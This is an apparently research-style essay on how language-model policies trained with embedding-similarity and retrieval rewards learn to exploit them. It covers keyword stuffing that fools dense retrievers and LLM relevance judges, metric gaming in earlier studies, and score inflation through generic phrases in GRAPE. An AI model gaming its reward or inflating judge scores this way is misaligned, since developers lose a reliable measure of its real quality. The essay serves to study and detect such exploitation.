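# How language models learn to exploit embedding-similarity and retrieval rewards

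## Similarity scores, retrieval metrics and how they become rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on texts to imitate. The model writes texts, each text gets a score, and a training step makes high-scoring texts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every text it might write. The score can come from human raters, from a program that checks answers to arithmetic problems, or from a second language model. It can also come from a text encoder, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, or from a search engine, which ranks documents for a query. Engineers built encoders and search engines to find documents, not to train language models, and how they work explains much of what happens when developers use them for training.

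### Encoders and contrastive training

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text or an image into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. That vector is the text's embedding. To make nearby vectors stand for related texts, developers use contrastive training, and Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, gave a version simple enough to follow in full. They took two BERT networks (BERT was a small language model of that period), one for questions and one for passages from Wikipedia, each producing vectors of 768 numbers. Every training example holds a question $q$, a passage $p^+$ that answers it, and some passages $p^-_j$ that do not, the negatives. The loss, which training pushes down, is

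$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p^-_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply differences count. (Karpukhin and colleagues in effect set it to 1.)

The fraction is the probability of picking the right passage from the candidates. If the right passage has similarity 0.8, two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.2, and the temperature is 0.1, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training then adjusts the network to raise the 0.8 and lower the other two. Adding 0.1 to all three similarities would leave the fraction unchanged, because for any one query the loss depends only on the gaps between the candidates' similarities. Their overall level doesn't matter in search, which uses only the order, but it can cause problems when someone uses the similarity itself as a reward.

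How well a retriever learns depends heavily on its negatives, the wrong passages it is trained to score below the right one. Random passages are too easy to tell apart from the right one. Reusing the answers to the other questions in the same training batch works better and takes little extra computation, since a batch of 128 questions gives each question 127 negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues added one harder negative per question, a passage that lacked the answer but scored well under BM25, the standard ranking formula based on shared words. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compiles results on the MS MARCO benchmark, measured by mean reciprocal rank (one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, averaged over queries). The score was 0.261 with in-batch negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives, and 0.330 with wrong passages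 that the retriever itself kept ranking highly during training.

Later encoders follow a similar recipe at a larger scale. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from language models of up to 8 billion parameters and trained them first on about 150 million synthetic text pairs, then on a smaller, cleaner set. They still used a loss of this family. Their largest encoder produces vectors of 4,096 numbers.

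### What cosine similarity measures

The usual choice for $s$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings after scaling each to length one:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. It depends only on direction, so doubling the length of either vector doesn't change it.

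It is less clear what a given value means. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary for some linear models, because it depends on training choices unrelated to meaning. Their proofs do not cover deep text encoders, so they show only that the same problem might occur there. A more practical problem is that some encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow part of the space, a property called anisotropy, so that even unrelated texts score high. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts score under the same encoder. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a particular encoder.

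### How a retriever ranks, and how researchers grade the ranking

A dense retriever embeds every document in advance and stores the vectors in an index. It then embeds each incoming query and returns the $k$ documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each document together and reorders the first results.

Embeddings can match paraphrases that word matching often misses. In an example from Karpukhin and colleagues, a word-based system has trouble connecting the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" to a passage that answers it by describing an actor "portraying the villain Sauron". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their embedding-based retriever put a passage with the answer among the first 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for the word-based BM25. It scored lower than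 BM25 on SQuAD, 63.2% against 68.8%, probably in part because the annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and reused its words.

Two measures grade such rankings. Recall@k is the share of all relevant documents that reach the top $k$:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant documents in the top } k}{\text{all relevant documents}}$$

The other, nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), also counts how high they stand. In the yes-or-no form that *LaPraDoR* (2022) sets out,

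$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and IDCG@k is the DCG of the best possible order. BEIR, a widely used collection of 18 retrieval datasets, standardises on nDCG@10 and Recall@100, according to *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023).

When a query has a single relevant document, the best order puts it first, so IDCG is $1/\log_2 2 = 1$. Moving the document from rank 2 to rank 1 raises nDCG from $1/\log_2 3 \approx 0.63$ to 1, while Recall@10 stays at 1. Moving it from rank 10 to rank 9 adds only about 0.01 to nDCG@10, but moving it from rank 11 to rank 10 adds 0.29, because a document at rank 11 is outside the top 10 and scores nothing. If a change raises the document's similarity to the query but not its rank, neither metric improves.

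### From a score to a training step

A common way of turning such scores into training is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs. A program gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an output is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

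Training then makes outputs with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

In a hypothetical training step, the policy writes four rewrites of a user's query. Each rewrite's reward is its nDCG@10 for the one passage that answers the query. The four rewards have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.36.

| Rewrite | Rank of the passage | Reward | Advantage | Probability multiplied by |
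|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | +1.31 | 1.14 |
| B | 2 | 0.63 | +0.27 | 1.03 |
| C | 3 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.99 |
| D | 14 | 0.00 | −1.49 | 0.86 |

The last column uses an approximation from *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), in which one step changes the logarithm of an output's probability by the learning rate times the advantage. The learning rate is 0.1, far larger than a real one, to make the effect visible. Rewrite C retrieved the passage at rank 3, a decent result, but it becomes slightly less likely because the group's average reward was higher.

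The approximation treats the four rewrites as separate, but they share the network's weights, so making A more likely also makes its features more likely in other texts. GRPO in its basic form also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage. If A ranked high because of the word "villain" but also contained "detailed information", this step makes both more likely. Over thousands of groups, the effect on the irrelevant phrase should average out, unless the phrase also correlates with higher reward. To limit how far the policy moves, a clipping rule caps how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually its own starting point.

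Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in reward into large advantages. If the rewards are cosine similarities of 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A spread of 0.03, which may correspond to no difference any reader would notice, then affects the policy update about as strongly as the whole range from rank 1 to rank 14. When all four rewrites leave the passage outside the top ten, every reward and advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

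### Why developers choose these rewards

Developers call a similarity reward dense because almost every output gets its own score, so almost every group carries a signal. Similarity rewards are also cheap and tolerate paraphrase. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) make the case for all three advantages in *Shaping Explanations*. They wanted a model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Grading each explanation with a large language model would have been slow and expensive. ROUGE, a metric that counts overlapping words, is cheap but rewards copying key terms. So they embedded each explanation with a small encoder of 600 million parameters and rewarded its cosine similarity to a tutor's explanation. Because all explanations were somewhat similar, they subtracted the similarity to an average embedding and multiplied the remainder by four, which spread the rewards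 over most of the range from 0 to 1. Separate rewards covered the correct final answer and the format.

The policy trained with the similarity reward ranked highest when three outside language models compared explanations in pairs. Its Elo rating was 1554, compared with 1507 for the policy trained on ROUGE, 1481 for the one trained on a language-model judge, and 1467 for the baseline. Pappone and colleagues add that the encoder could still be "gamed in unforeseen ways".

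Ranking rewards are easy to set up because they need only a working search engine and, for each query, one document known to be correct. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) describes how to get these pairs of queries and documents without human labels. A language model reads a document and writes a question that the document answers, and the document becomes the target for that question.

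### Three positions for the policy

In the first arrangement, the policy writes the query, while the documents and the retriever stay fixed. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) trained a query rewriter for CLIP, an encoder that places images and texts in one space, so that a description in Chinese, for example, would retrieve the right photograph. If the target ranks $r$ among $N$ candidates, the reward is $1 - 2(r-1)/(N-1)$, which falls linearly from 1 at the top rank to −1 at the bottom. They preferred this to raw similarity because of score inflation, a rise in similarity to nearly all candidates at once. *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025) instead uses the sum of nDCG@10 and a weighted Recall@100, which rewards placing relevant documents high in the top 10 and finding more of them in the top 100.

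The policy can also write the document. In *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the change in nDCG@5 when a rewritten document replaces the original and the rest of the collection stays the same. The paper considers query–document similarity as an alternative and notes that this signal is dense but leaves out the other documents in the index.

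Finally, the policy may write an answer, which an encoder compares with a reference text without any search. Pappone and colleagues score explanations this way. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) also uses this method, with a score that combines cosine similarity, a check for contradictions and a count of matching names and entities. The reward is +1 if the total is above a threshold and −1 otherwise.

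How closely the reward matches its purpose differs across these three cases. If a strange-looking query retrieves the right document, the user has what they need, and nobody has to read the query. A document at the top of the results helps the searcher only if it deserves to rank there. An answer is what the user receives, so a higher cosine similarity helps only if the text is better to read or more correct.

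### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation, more commonly called reward hacking, means raising the reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure, or while making that quality worse. There are several competing formal definitions.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They show that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every useful reward is therefore hackable in principle, so this definition is a poor guide to any particular training run. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking in a given run by comparison with a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, as average traffic speed correlates with short commutes when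 people drive normally. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that never tracked the true reward, and the base policy's true reward provides a clear threshold for hacking.

That threshold is too lenient for a developer who has to decide when to stop training. Suppose human graders score a policy's answers 60 out of 100 at the start, 70 halfway through training and 65 at the end, while the reward climbs throughout. This is not hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because 65 is above 60. But in the second half the policy gained reward by giving worse answers, which is exploitation under the broader definition. The broader definition also covers a run in which the reward rises and quality stays flat.

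Nobody can observe true quality directly, so in practice we check whether an independent measure rises with the reward. This can be any test of the intended quality that the policy wasn't trained on, such as human grades, the accuracy of a downstream system, or a search over new queries. A measure can be less independent than it looks. For example, a second encoder trained on much the same text pairs as the first may share its errors, so its score may rise along with the first one's.

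The test separates exploitation from legitimate optimisation, which can look similar. Replacing "bad guy" with "villain" tailors the wording to the retrieval system, but the gain is real if the passage with the answer moves up. Noise in the metric is also distinct from exploitation. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of highly ranked passages without a relevance label are in fact relevant, so a policy can find a relevant passage and earn nothing for it. Such errors make comparisons less reliable but do not necessarily push the policy in any direction. If they follow a pattern, though, the policy can learn to exploit it. An outside attack differs in who does the optimising. An attacker who plants a misleading text in a search index does so deliberately, whereas a policy can learn exploitation through ordinary training without anyone intending it. Both may rely on the same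 weakness in an encoder, but a successful attack shows only that a high-scoring text exists, not that a policy would learn to write it during training.

### Three ways a learned metric rewards the wrong thing

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022; published at ACL 2023) is the classic demonstration for text. It used small, specialised models and metrics trained on human or simulated labels, so its numbers are out of date, but its account of the causes has held up better.

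Wrong labels are the first cause. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids from a million examples, of which 500 (0.05%) were invalid grids labelled valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other example did. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out data but accepted all of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. When a generator was trained with the classifier's scores as its reward, about 85% of its grids soon ended in 7. The reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. Training a generator to imitate the same flawed data, without a reward, produced 74.7% valid grids.

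Correct labels can also mislead a metric when a harmless feature happens to accompany good examples. In a set of expert-marked translations from Chinese, 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") were in passages without errors. A translation model rewarded by a metric trained on those marks began adding ellipses, until more than three quarters of its sampled translations contained one. Its BLEU score, an independent measure based on word sequences shared with a human translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before. Another run produced the word "conduct" where it made no sense.

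The third cause is covariate shift, in which the policy writes texts unlike any in the metric's training data, so the metric's scores for them have no basis. In one experiment, the reward came from a classifier of summary faithfulness whose training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens. The summariser trained on this reward ended up writing summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. Another experiment used BLEURT as the reward, a translation metric whose training data contained very few long or repetitive texts. The average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, while translations of long sources became increasingly repetitive.

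An encoder is also a learned metric, and each of the three causes plausibly has a counterpart in it. Contrastive training treats some relevant passages as negatives because they are unlabelled, so those labels are wrong. Phrases that happen to accompany good matches in the training pairs could mislead the encoder in the same way as the ellipsis. Covariate shift is perhaps the most worrying of the three, because the training pairs are mostly coherent text and a similarity reward alone doesn't keep a policy's writing coherent.

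## Keyword stuffing, from web spam to neural rankers

The oldest way to exploit a text-ranking score is to add a query's words to a text that doesn't answer the query. Google's spam policies call this keyword stuffing and define it as filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate its rank. Spammers developed it against search engines that counted words, but it still raises the scores that many neural rankers give, including the kinds of rankers that developers now use as rewards.

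Honest query expansion also adds words, but they are words that a relevant text would contain. For the query "do goldfish grow", a search system might add "carp", "size" and "tank", because pages that answer the question tend to use them. The documents don't change, so the results improve only if the longer query finds better ones. *QUESTER* (Satouf, Zong and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model with GRPO to write such keywords for BM25. On the 2019 queries of the TREC Deep Learning track, a public evaluation in which people grade the relevance of passages, nDCG@10 rose from 0.506 with the original queries to 0.631 with the model's keywords.

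Adding words to a document can also be legitimate. An indexing method called Doc2Query appends questions that the document probably answers, so that people who phrase their search differently can still find it. Putting "do goldfish grow" in the footer of a casino's web page is much the same edit, except that the rest of the page doesn't answer the question. A formula that counts words can't measure that difference.

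### What BM25 pays for

BM25 adds up a contribution from each word $t$ of the query $q$ that occurs in the document $d$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is larger for words that few documents contain. The constant $k_1$ sets how quickly the gain from repeating a word shrinks, and $b$ sets how strongly the formula corrects for document length.

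With $k_1 = 1.2$ and no length correction ($b = 0$), the fraction becomes $2.2f/(f+1.2)$. One occurrence of the word gives 1.0, five give 1.77 and fifty give 2.15. The 49 extra copies add 1.15, only slightly more than the first copy alone, and the value never exceeds 2.2.

The cap applies to each word separately, so a page can still raise its score by including more of the query's words. For a query of three equally rare words, a page with one of them fifty times scores 2.15 (times the IDF), a page with all three once scores 3.0, and a page with all three five times scores 5.3. A stuffer therefore does best by including every query word, especially the rare ones, and repeating each a few times. Length correction makes stuffing only slightly less effective. If a page of average length, 100 words, contains two query words once each and $b$ is 0.75, adding 49 copies of one word raises the total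 from 2.0 to 2.96, compared with 3.15 without the correction, mostly because the other word scores less on the longer page.

Simpler formulas had no such cap. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, uses as its example a version of TF-IDF in which a word's contribution is its share of the page's words multiplied by its IDF. If "apple" makes up 6 of 30 words and its IDF is 10, the page scores 2. A page containing only the word "apple" would score 10.

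### Web spam and its policing

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina catalogued spammers' techniques in the mid-2000s, with help from experts at a large search engine company. They defined spamming as any action meant to raise a page's rank without improving its true value, which is close to the definition of reward exploitation. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* similarly describes spam as mimicking the signals of quality without delivering quality.

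Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe several ways spammers manipulate the text of a page. Repeating a few words gives the page a high score for a few queries. Adding a large number of unrelated words, sometimes an entire dictionary, gives it a nonzero score for many queries, and works best for queries with rare words because few other pages contain them. Spammers also inserted keywords at random positions in copied news articles, partly to hide the repetition from filters, and combined sentences from different sources to produce pages quickly. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10–15% of web content was spam.

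These techniques leave statistical traces. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues labelled 17,168 English pages by hand and found that 13.8% were spam. They measured properties such as title length, how much a page shrinks when compressed (repetitive text shrinks more), and how common its three-word sequences are in English pages generally. Spam was frequent among pages whose sequences were unusually common, probably because the text was repetitive, and among pages whose sequences were unusually rare, probably because the words were chosen at random.

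Compression, the best single property for detecting spam, caught only 27.9% of it. A set of decision trees that combined all the properties caught 86.2% and wrongly flagged 199 of 14,804 legitimate pages. But the test pages came from the same crawl as the training pages, so the spammers had not had a chance to adapt. Ntoulas and colleagues noted that repeating a single common word would fool one of their measures.

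Search engines also have written rules. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages mainly to gain rank. The current version applies however the pages are made. Its examples include AI-generated pages that add no value for users, and pages that make little sense to a reader but contain search keywords. Google now also treats attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results as spam. Automated systems look for violations, human reviewers step in where needed, and offending sites can rank lower or disappear from the results. The rules depend on a page's purpose and its value to readers, and Google would have little need for them if a ranking score could measure either reliably.

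### Whether scoring by meaning ended the practice

Contrastive training doesn't stop an encoder from relying on shared words. In many training pairs the relevant passage repeats words from the question, so word overlap helps to pick out the right passage. Keyword stuffing may therefore still work, although in principle an encoder should make it unnecessary, because it can match "bad guy" to "villain", and useless, because it represents the whole text instead of counting words.

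If an encoder processes queries and documents in the same way, a document that consists only of the query gets the same embedding as the query. Their cosine similarity is exactly 1, even though the document doesn't answer the query.

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested for such preferences using pairs of documents that differed in one respect. They built the pairs from a dataset of facts in Wikipedia articles, so they knew which sentence answered each question. In tests of 250 questions each, retrievers gave higher scores to documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did, repeated the name, put the answer first or left out the text around the answer. Repetition had the weakest effect of the four.

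They then combined the effects. For the question of who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document contained the game's name twice, followed by a sentence about its mixed reviews. The other contained the answer, Ubisoft, between two copies of the same four sentences about a Nigerian town. Across eight retrieval models, the document with the answer scored higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of such pairs. The test is harsh because that document is also longer, mostly off-topic and has its answer in the middle, so the repeated name explains only part of the result.

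In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) measure the effect of the query's words more cleanly. They inserted the query one to three times at the start of random passages from the MS MARCO collection and of passages made of scrambled words. A retriever then ranked each manipulated passage against the whole collection of several million passages, and a reranker ranked it against BM25's top 100 passages. Two language models, acting as relevance judges, also graded the manipulated passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The table gives the share of manipulated passages that reached first place or, for the judges, the top grade.

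| Model | Type | Random passage, query once | Random passage, query three times | Scrambled words, query once | Scrambled words, query three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Dense retriever | 0.4% | 17.5% | 2.3% | 43.5% |
| BGE-large | Dense retriever | 0.0% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| E5, fine-tuned | Dense retriever | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.4% | 22.7% |
| MonoT5-base | Reranker | 7.6% | 29.3% | 10.5% | 32.8% |
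| MonoT5-large | Reranker | 4.5% | 27.2% | 16.7% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Judge | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With these dense retrievers, text containing one copy of the query rarely ranked first, but text containing three copies often did. This is probably because the embedding summarises the whole text, and three copies make up more of it. MS MARCO passages average about 58 words, so three copies of a five-word query make up about a fifth of the resulting text. Scrambled words may have worked better than real passages because they have no topic of their own to pull the embedding away from the query. Inserting the whole query also worked better than inserting its keywords separately. With BGE-base, scrambled text containing three sets of keywords ranked first 18.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for three copies of the query. The larger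 version of a model was not consistently more resistant to stuffing.

### Language models as relevance judges

Other tests gave mixed results on whether replacing an encoder with a language model helps as much as the judges' near-zero rates suggest. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, now old, on passages of 100 random words with the query inserted. GPT-4, with the simplest of three prompts, graded about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o largely avoided the error.

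They also found that GPT-4's grades agreed with those of human assessors about as well as human assessors agree with one another. A developer who checked only this agreement would have approved a judge that sometimes gave full marks to nonsense. The usual test passages come from real search systems, so almost none of them are nonsense with a query in the middle, but a policy in training can write such text.

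Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tried to separate the effect of a query's words from the effect of its meaning. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both human assessors and the model being tested had graded irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words ("These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size..."). Another said only that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping, and a third was the query itself. Gemma-3-4B gave the top grade to most of the passages that began with the query, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B mostly did not.

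The models all seldom gave the top grade to an irrelevant passage that began with a sentence answering the question. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words. That seems too strong, since the usual grading scale reserves the top grade for passages dedicated to the query, and such a passage arguably deserves a 2. Gemma's grading is harder to justify, because it graded the bare question above an answer to it.

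Larger open models are affected as well. In a preliminary study, *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted queries in eight languages into passages. With the query in English, the share of grades higher than the human grades rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. (The starting rates are from the paper's table; its text gives 19% and 23%.) With the query in Vietnamese, the shares were 31% and 36%.

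The Vietnamese result suggests that shared words are only part of the explanation, because a translated query shares few words with the original. The judges seem to treat a statement of the question in any language as evidence of an answer. If so, a filter that looks for repeated query words will miss some inserted queries. Vo and colleagues also tried a defence in which a language model removes suspicious text before grading. The model mostly left inserted queries in place until they told it to look for them, and even then it missed some paraphrased ones.

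Plain stuffing is easier to catch with a classifier trained for the purpose. Tamber and Lin trained one that missed at most 2.2% of the passages with an inserted query on any of seven datasets, and wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.2% of normal passages. But it missed up to 11.6% of the inserted queries when they changed a different part of the training data, the off-topic sentences inserted into relevant passages. As with Ntoulas and colleagues' decision trees, a classifier that does well on familiar spam may not do well elsewhere.

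None of these studies tested the strongest language models of 2026, which may well ignore inserted queries. But developers tend to use small, cheap models for rewards, as Pappone and colleagues did, and the retrievers and rerankers in the table are also small.

### Spammers and trained policies

Spammers learn slowly what raises a page's rank, because after each change they have to wait for the search engine to crawl the page again. Even then, they can't easily tell whether a new rank is due to their change, competitors' edits or an update to the engine. Google warned that its March 2024 update might take up to a month to roll out, with rankings fluctuating during the rollout. Google's spam policies also forbid automated queries for checking ranks.

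A policy in training gets a score for every attempt, and the ranker and collection behind that score usually stay fixed. Satouf and colleagues' model wrote ten lists of keywords for each of 96,000 queries, or 960,000 scored attempts, in about two days on a single GPU. At that rate, a policy can learn to exploit an advantage too small for a spammer to notice among the fluctuations of a live search engine.

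The history of web spam is therefore a better guide to which weaknesses exist than to whether or how fast a policy will find them. A spammer can decide to dump a dictionary into a page, but training can only reinforce what the policy happens to write. A language model that starts out writing ordinary prose will almost never produce a dictionary or a string of scrambled words, but it will quite often restate the question before answering. If the restatement raises the score, GRPO makes it more common from the first steps of training. So I expect a policy that writes documents or answers to begin stuffing by restating the query, perhaps more than once.

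Spammers also face deterrents that a policy does not. Search engines can remove their pages from the index and change filters in response to new tricks. A policy loses reward only for what the reward function penalises, so an exploit that works early in a run will normally keep working until the end unless someone reads the outputs and intervenes.

For a policy that writes queries, however, keyword stuffing may be the right behaviour. Satouf and colleagues' prompt asks for only single keywords separated by commas. Queries in this form retrieved passages that human assessors graded as more relevant, although a web page written the same way would break Google's rules.

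## Generic text that raises similarity to everything

Keyword stuffing raises a score by repeating the query. A policy can also raise an encoder's score with phrases that have little to do with the query, such as "atmosphere and mood", because such phrases bring a text slightly closer to almost everything in the collection. This score inflation doesn't make the right candidate easier to find.

### Score inflation in GRAPE

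The clearest example comes from GRAPE, the query rewriter that Zhang and colleagues built for CLIP. For text queries, the policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, which wrote eight English rewrites of each query. GRAPE's own reward depends on the target photograph's rank, but in an experiment on a Chinese version of the Flickr30k collection, they also tried rewarding the plain cosine similarity between the rewrite and the target.

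With that reward, similarity to the target rose throughout training while Recall@1, the share of queries whose target ranked first, fell steadily. The paper plots both trends but gives no figures for them in its text. The rewrites came to include many phrases such as "real-world environment" and "atmosphere and mood", which fit almost any photograph.

Falling recall means that, for many queries, some other photograph gained more similarity than the target did. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that nearly all candidates gained similarity. The phrases make that plausible, but Zhang and colleagues describe measuring only similarity to the target.

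Retrieval improved with the rank-based reward. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained rewriter with the same model before training, on five datasets and three versions of CLIP. Average Recall@10 rose from 67.7% to 74.2% with ViT-B/32, from 69.9% to 76.5% with ViT-B/16, and from 71.9% to 76.8% with ViT-L/14. The paper's headline gain of 4.9 points matches only the ViT-L/14 result. The other two gains are larger, at 6.5 and 6.6 points.

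The trained rewriter had learned to name things that a literal translation left out, such as the "baseball player" implied by one Chinese query. It also shortened Wikipedia passages from an average of 533 words to about 45, and reached a Recall@10 of 82.8% on them with ViT-B/16. Brevity alone doesn't explain this score, because the untrained model reached only 73.7% when prompted for short rewrites. The much larger GPT-5.4 reached 78.4%.

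### Why the score rises while the ranking gets worse

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a short derivation. Let $\mu$ be the average of all the photographs' embeddings. Each photograph's embedding is then this mean plus a part of its own, $z_i = \mu + \tilde{z}_i$. All embeddings have length one, so a query $q$ has the cosine similarity

$$q \cdot z_i = q \cdot \mu + q \cdot \tilde{z}_i$$

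The term $q \cdot \mu$ is the same for every photograph. If we compare the target $z^+$ with a competitor $z^-$, it cancels:

$$q \cdot z^+ - q \cdot z^- = q \cdot (\tilde{z}^+ - \tilde{z}^-)$$

A rewrite whose embedding points more towards the mean therefore earns a higher similarity reward, but the increase in $q \cdot \mu$ does not improve the ranking.

Suppose a collection holds two photographs, one of a dog on a lawn with embedding (0.95, 0.312, 0) and one of a cat on a lawn with embedding (0.95, −0.312, 0), and the user wants the one of the dog. The first number represents what the photographs share, the second separates dogs from cats, and the third represents anything in a query that matches neither photograph.

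| | Specific query | Generic query |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.4, 0.768) | (0.98, −0.02, 0.198) |
| Similarity to the dog | 0.600 | 0.925 |
| Similarity to the cat | 0.350 | 0.937 |
| Rank of the dog | 1 | 2 |
| GRAPE's ranking reward | +1 | −1 |

The generic query scores much higher and returns the wrong photograph. The order reversed because the query lost its leaning towards dogs, not because it moved towards the mean. Losing that leaning lowered its similarity by only 0.13, while moving along the shared direction raised it by 0.46. If these two queries formed a GRPO group, the similarity reward would give the generic one an advantage of +1 and the specific one −1, and the ranking reward would do the opposite.

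### Anisotropy and hubs

Score inflation is easy to confuse with two older findings about embeddings. One is anisotropy, the uneven spread of embeddings across directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured it as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if embeddings were spread evenly. The average was above 0 in almost all layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. The paper described the embeddings as occupying a narrow cone.

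Later work qualified that description. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced the high similarities to a few "rogue" dimensions, and *IsoScore* (2021) argued that even highly anisotropic embeddings need not form a cone. For example, a cigar-shaped cloud centred on the origin is anisotropic, but its mean is zero. It therefore has no shared component that a policy could exploit. Score inflation depends on the length of the mean vector, however many dimensions contribute to it.

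Hubs are items that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each item in a dataset appeared in the other items' lists of nearest neighbours. In random data with 3 dimensions, the counts stayed fairly close to their average. With 100 dimensions, a few points had extremely high counts. Most of the 50 real datasets they examined were skewed in the same direction. Low, Borgelt and colleagues (2013), in *The Hubness Phenomenon*, attributed hubs to uneven density in the data rather than to high dimensionality as such.

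Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, linked hubs to the mean of the data, $\mu$. For two items $h$ and $l$ and a random item $x$ from the same data, the expected difference between $h$'s and $l$'s similarity to $x$ is $(h-l)\cdot\mu$. The item more similar to the mean is therefore more similar, on average, to the rest of the data. In a synthetic collection of 1,000 items in ten clusters, moving the origin to the mean removed the largest hubs. The share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that came from its own cluster rose from 22.7% to 31.6%.

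Text-to-video search also has hubs. On a standard benchmark, *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found that a few videos were retrieved extremely often and others never. The mean probably doesn't fully explain these hubs, since *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that methods that rescale the similarities reduce them better than centring does.

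Anisotropy is a property of an encoder's embeddings and a hub is an item in a collection, so both can exist without a policy. Score inflation is a change in what a policy writes during training. The three are related because a query that points exactly along the mean ranks photographs by how close they are to the mean. A fully generic query would therefore return the same typical photographs, many of them hubs, whatever the user had asked for.

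### Do embeddings share a direction?

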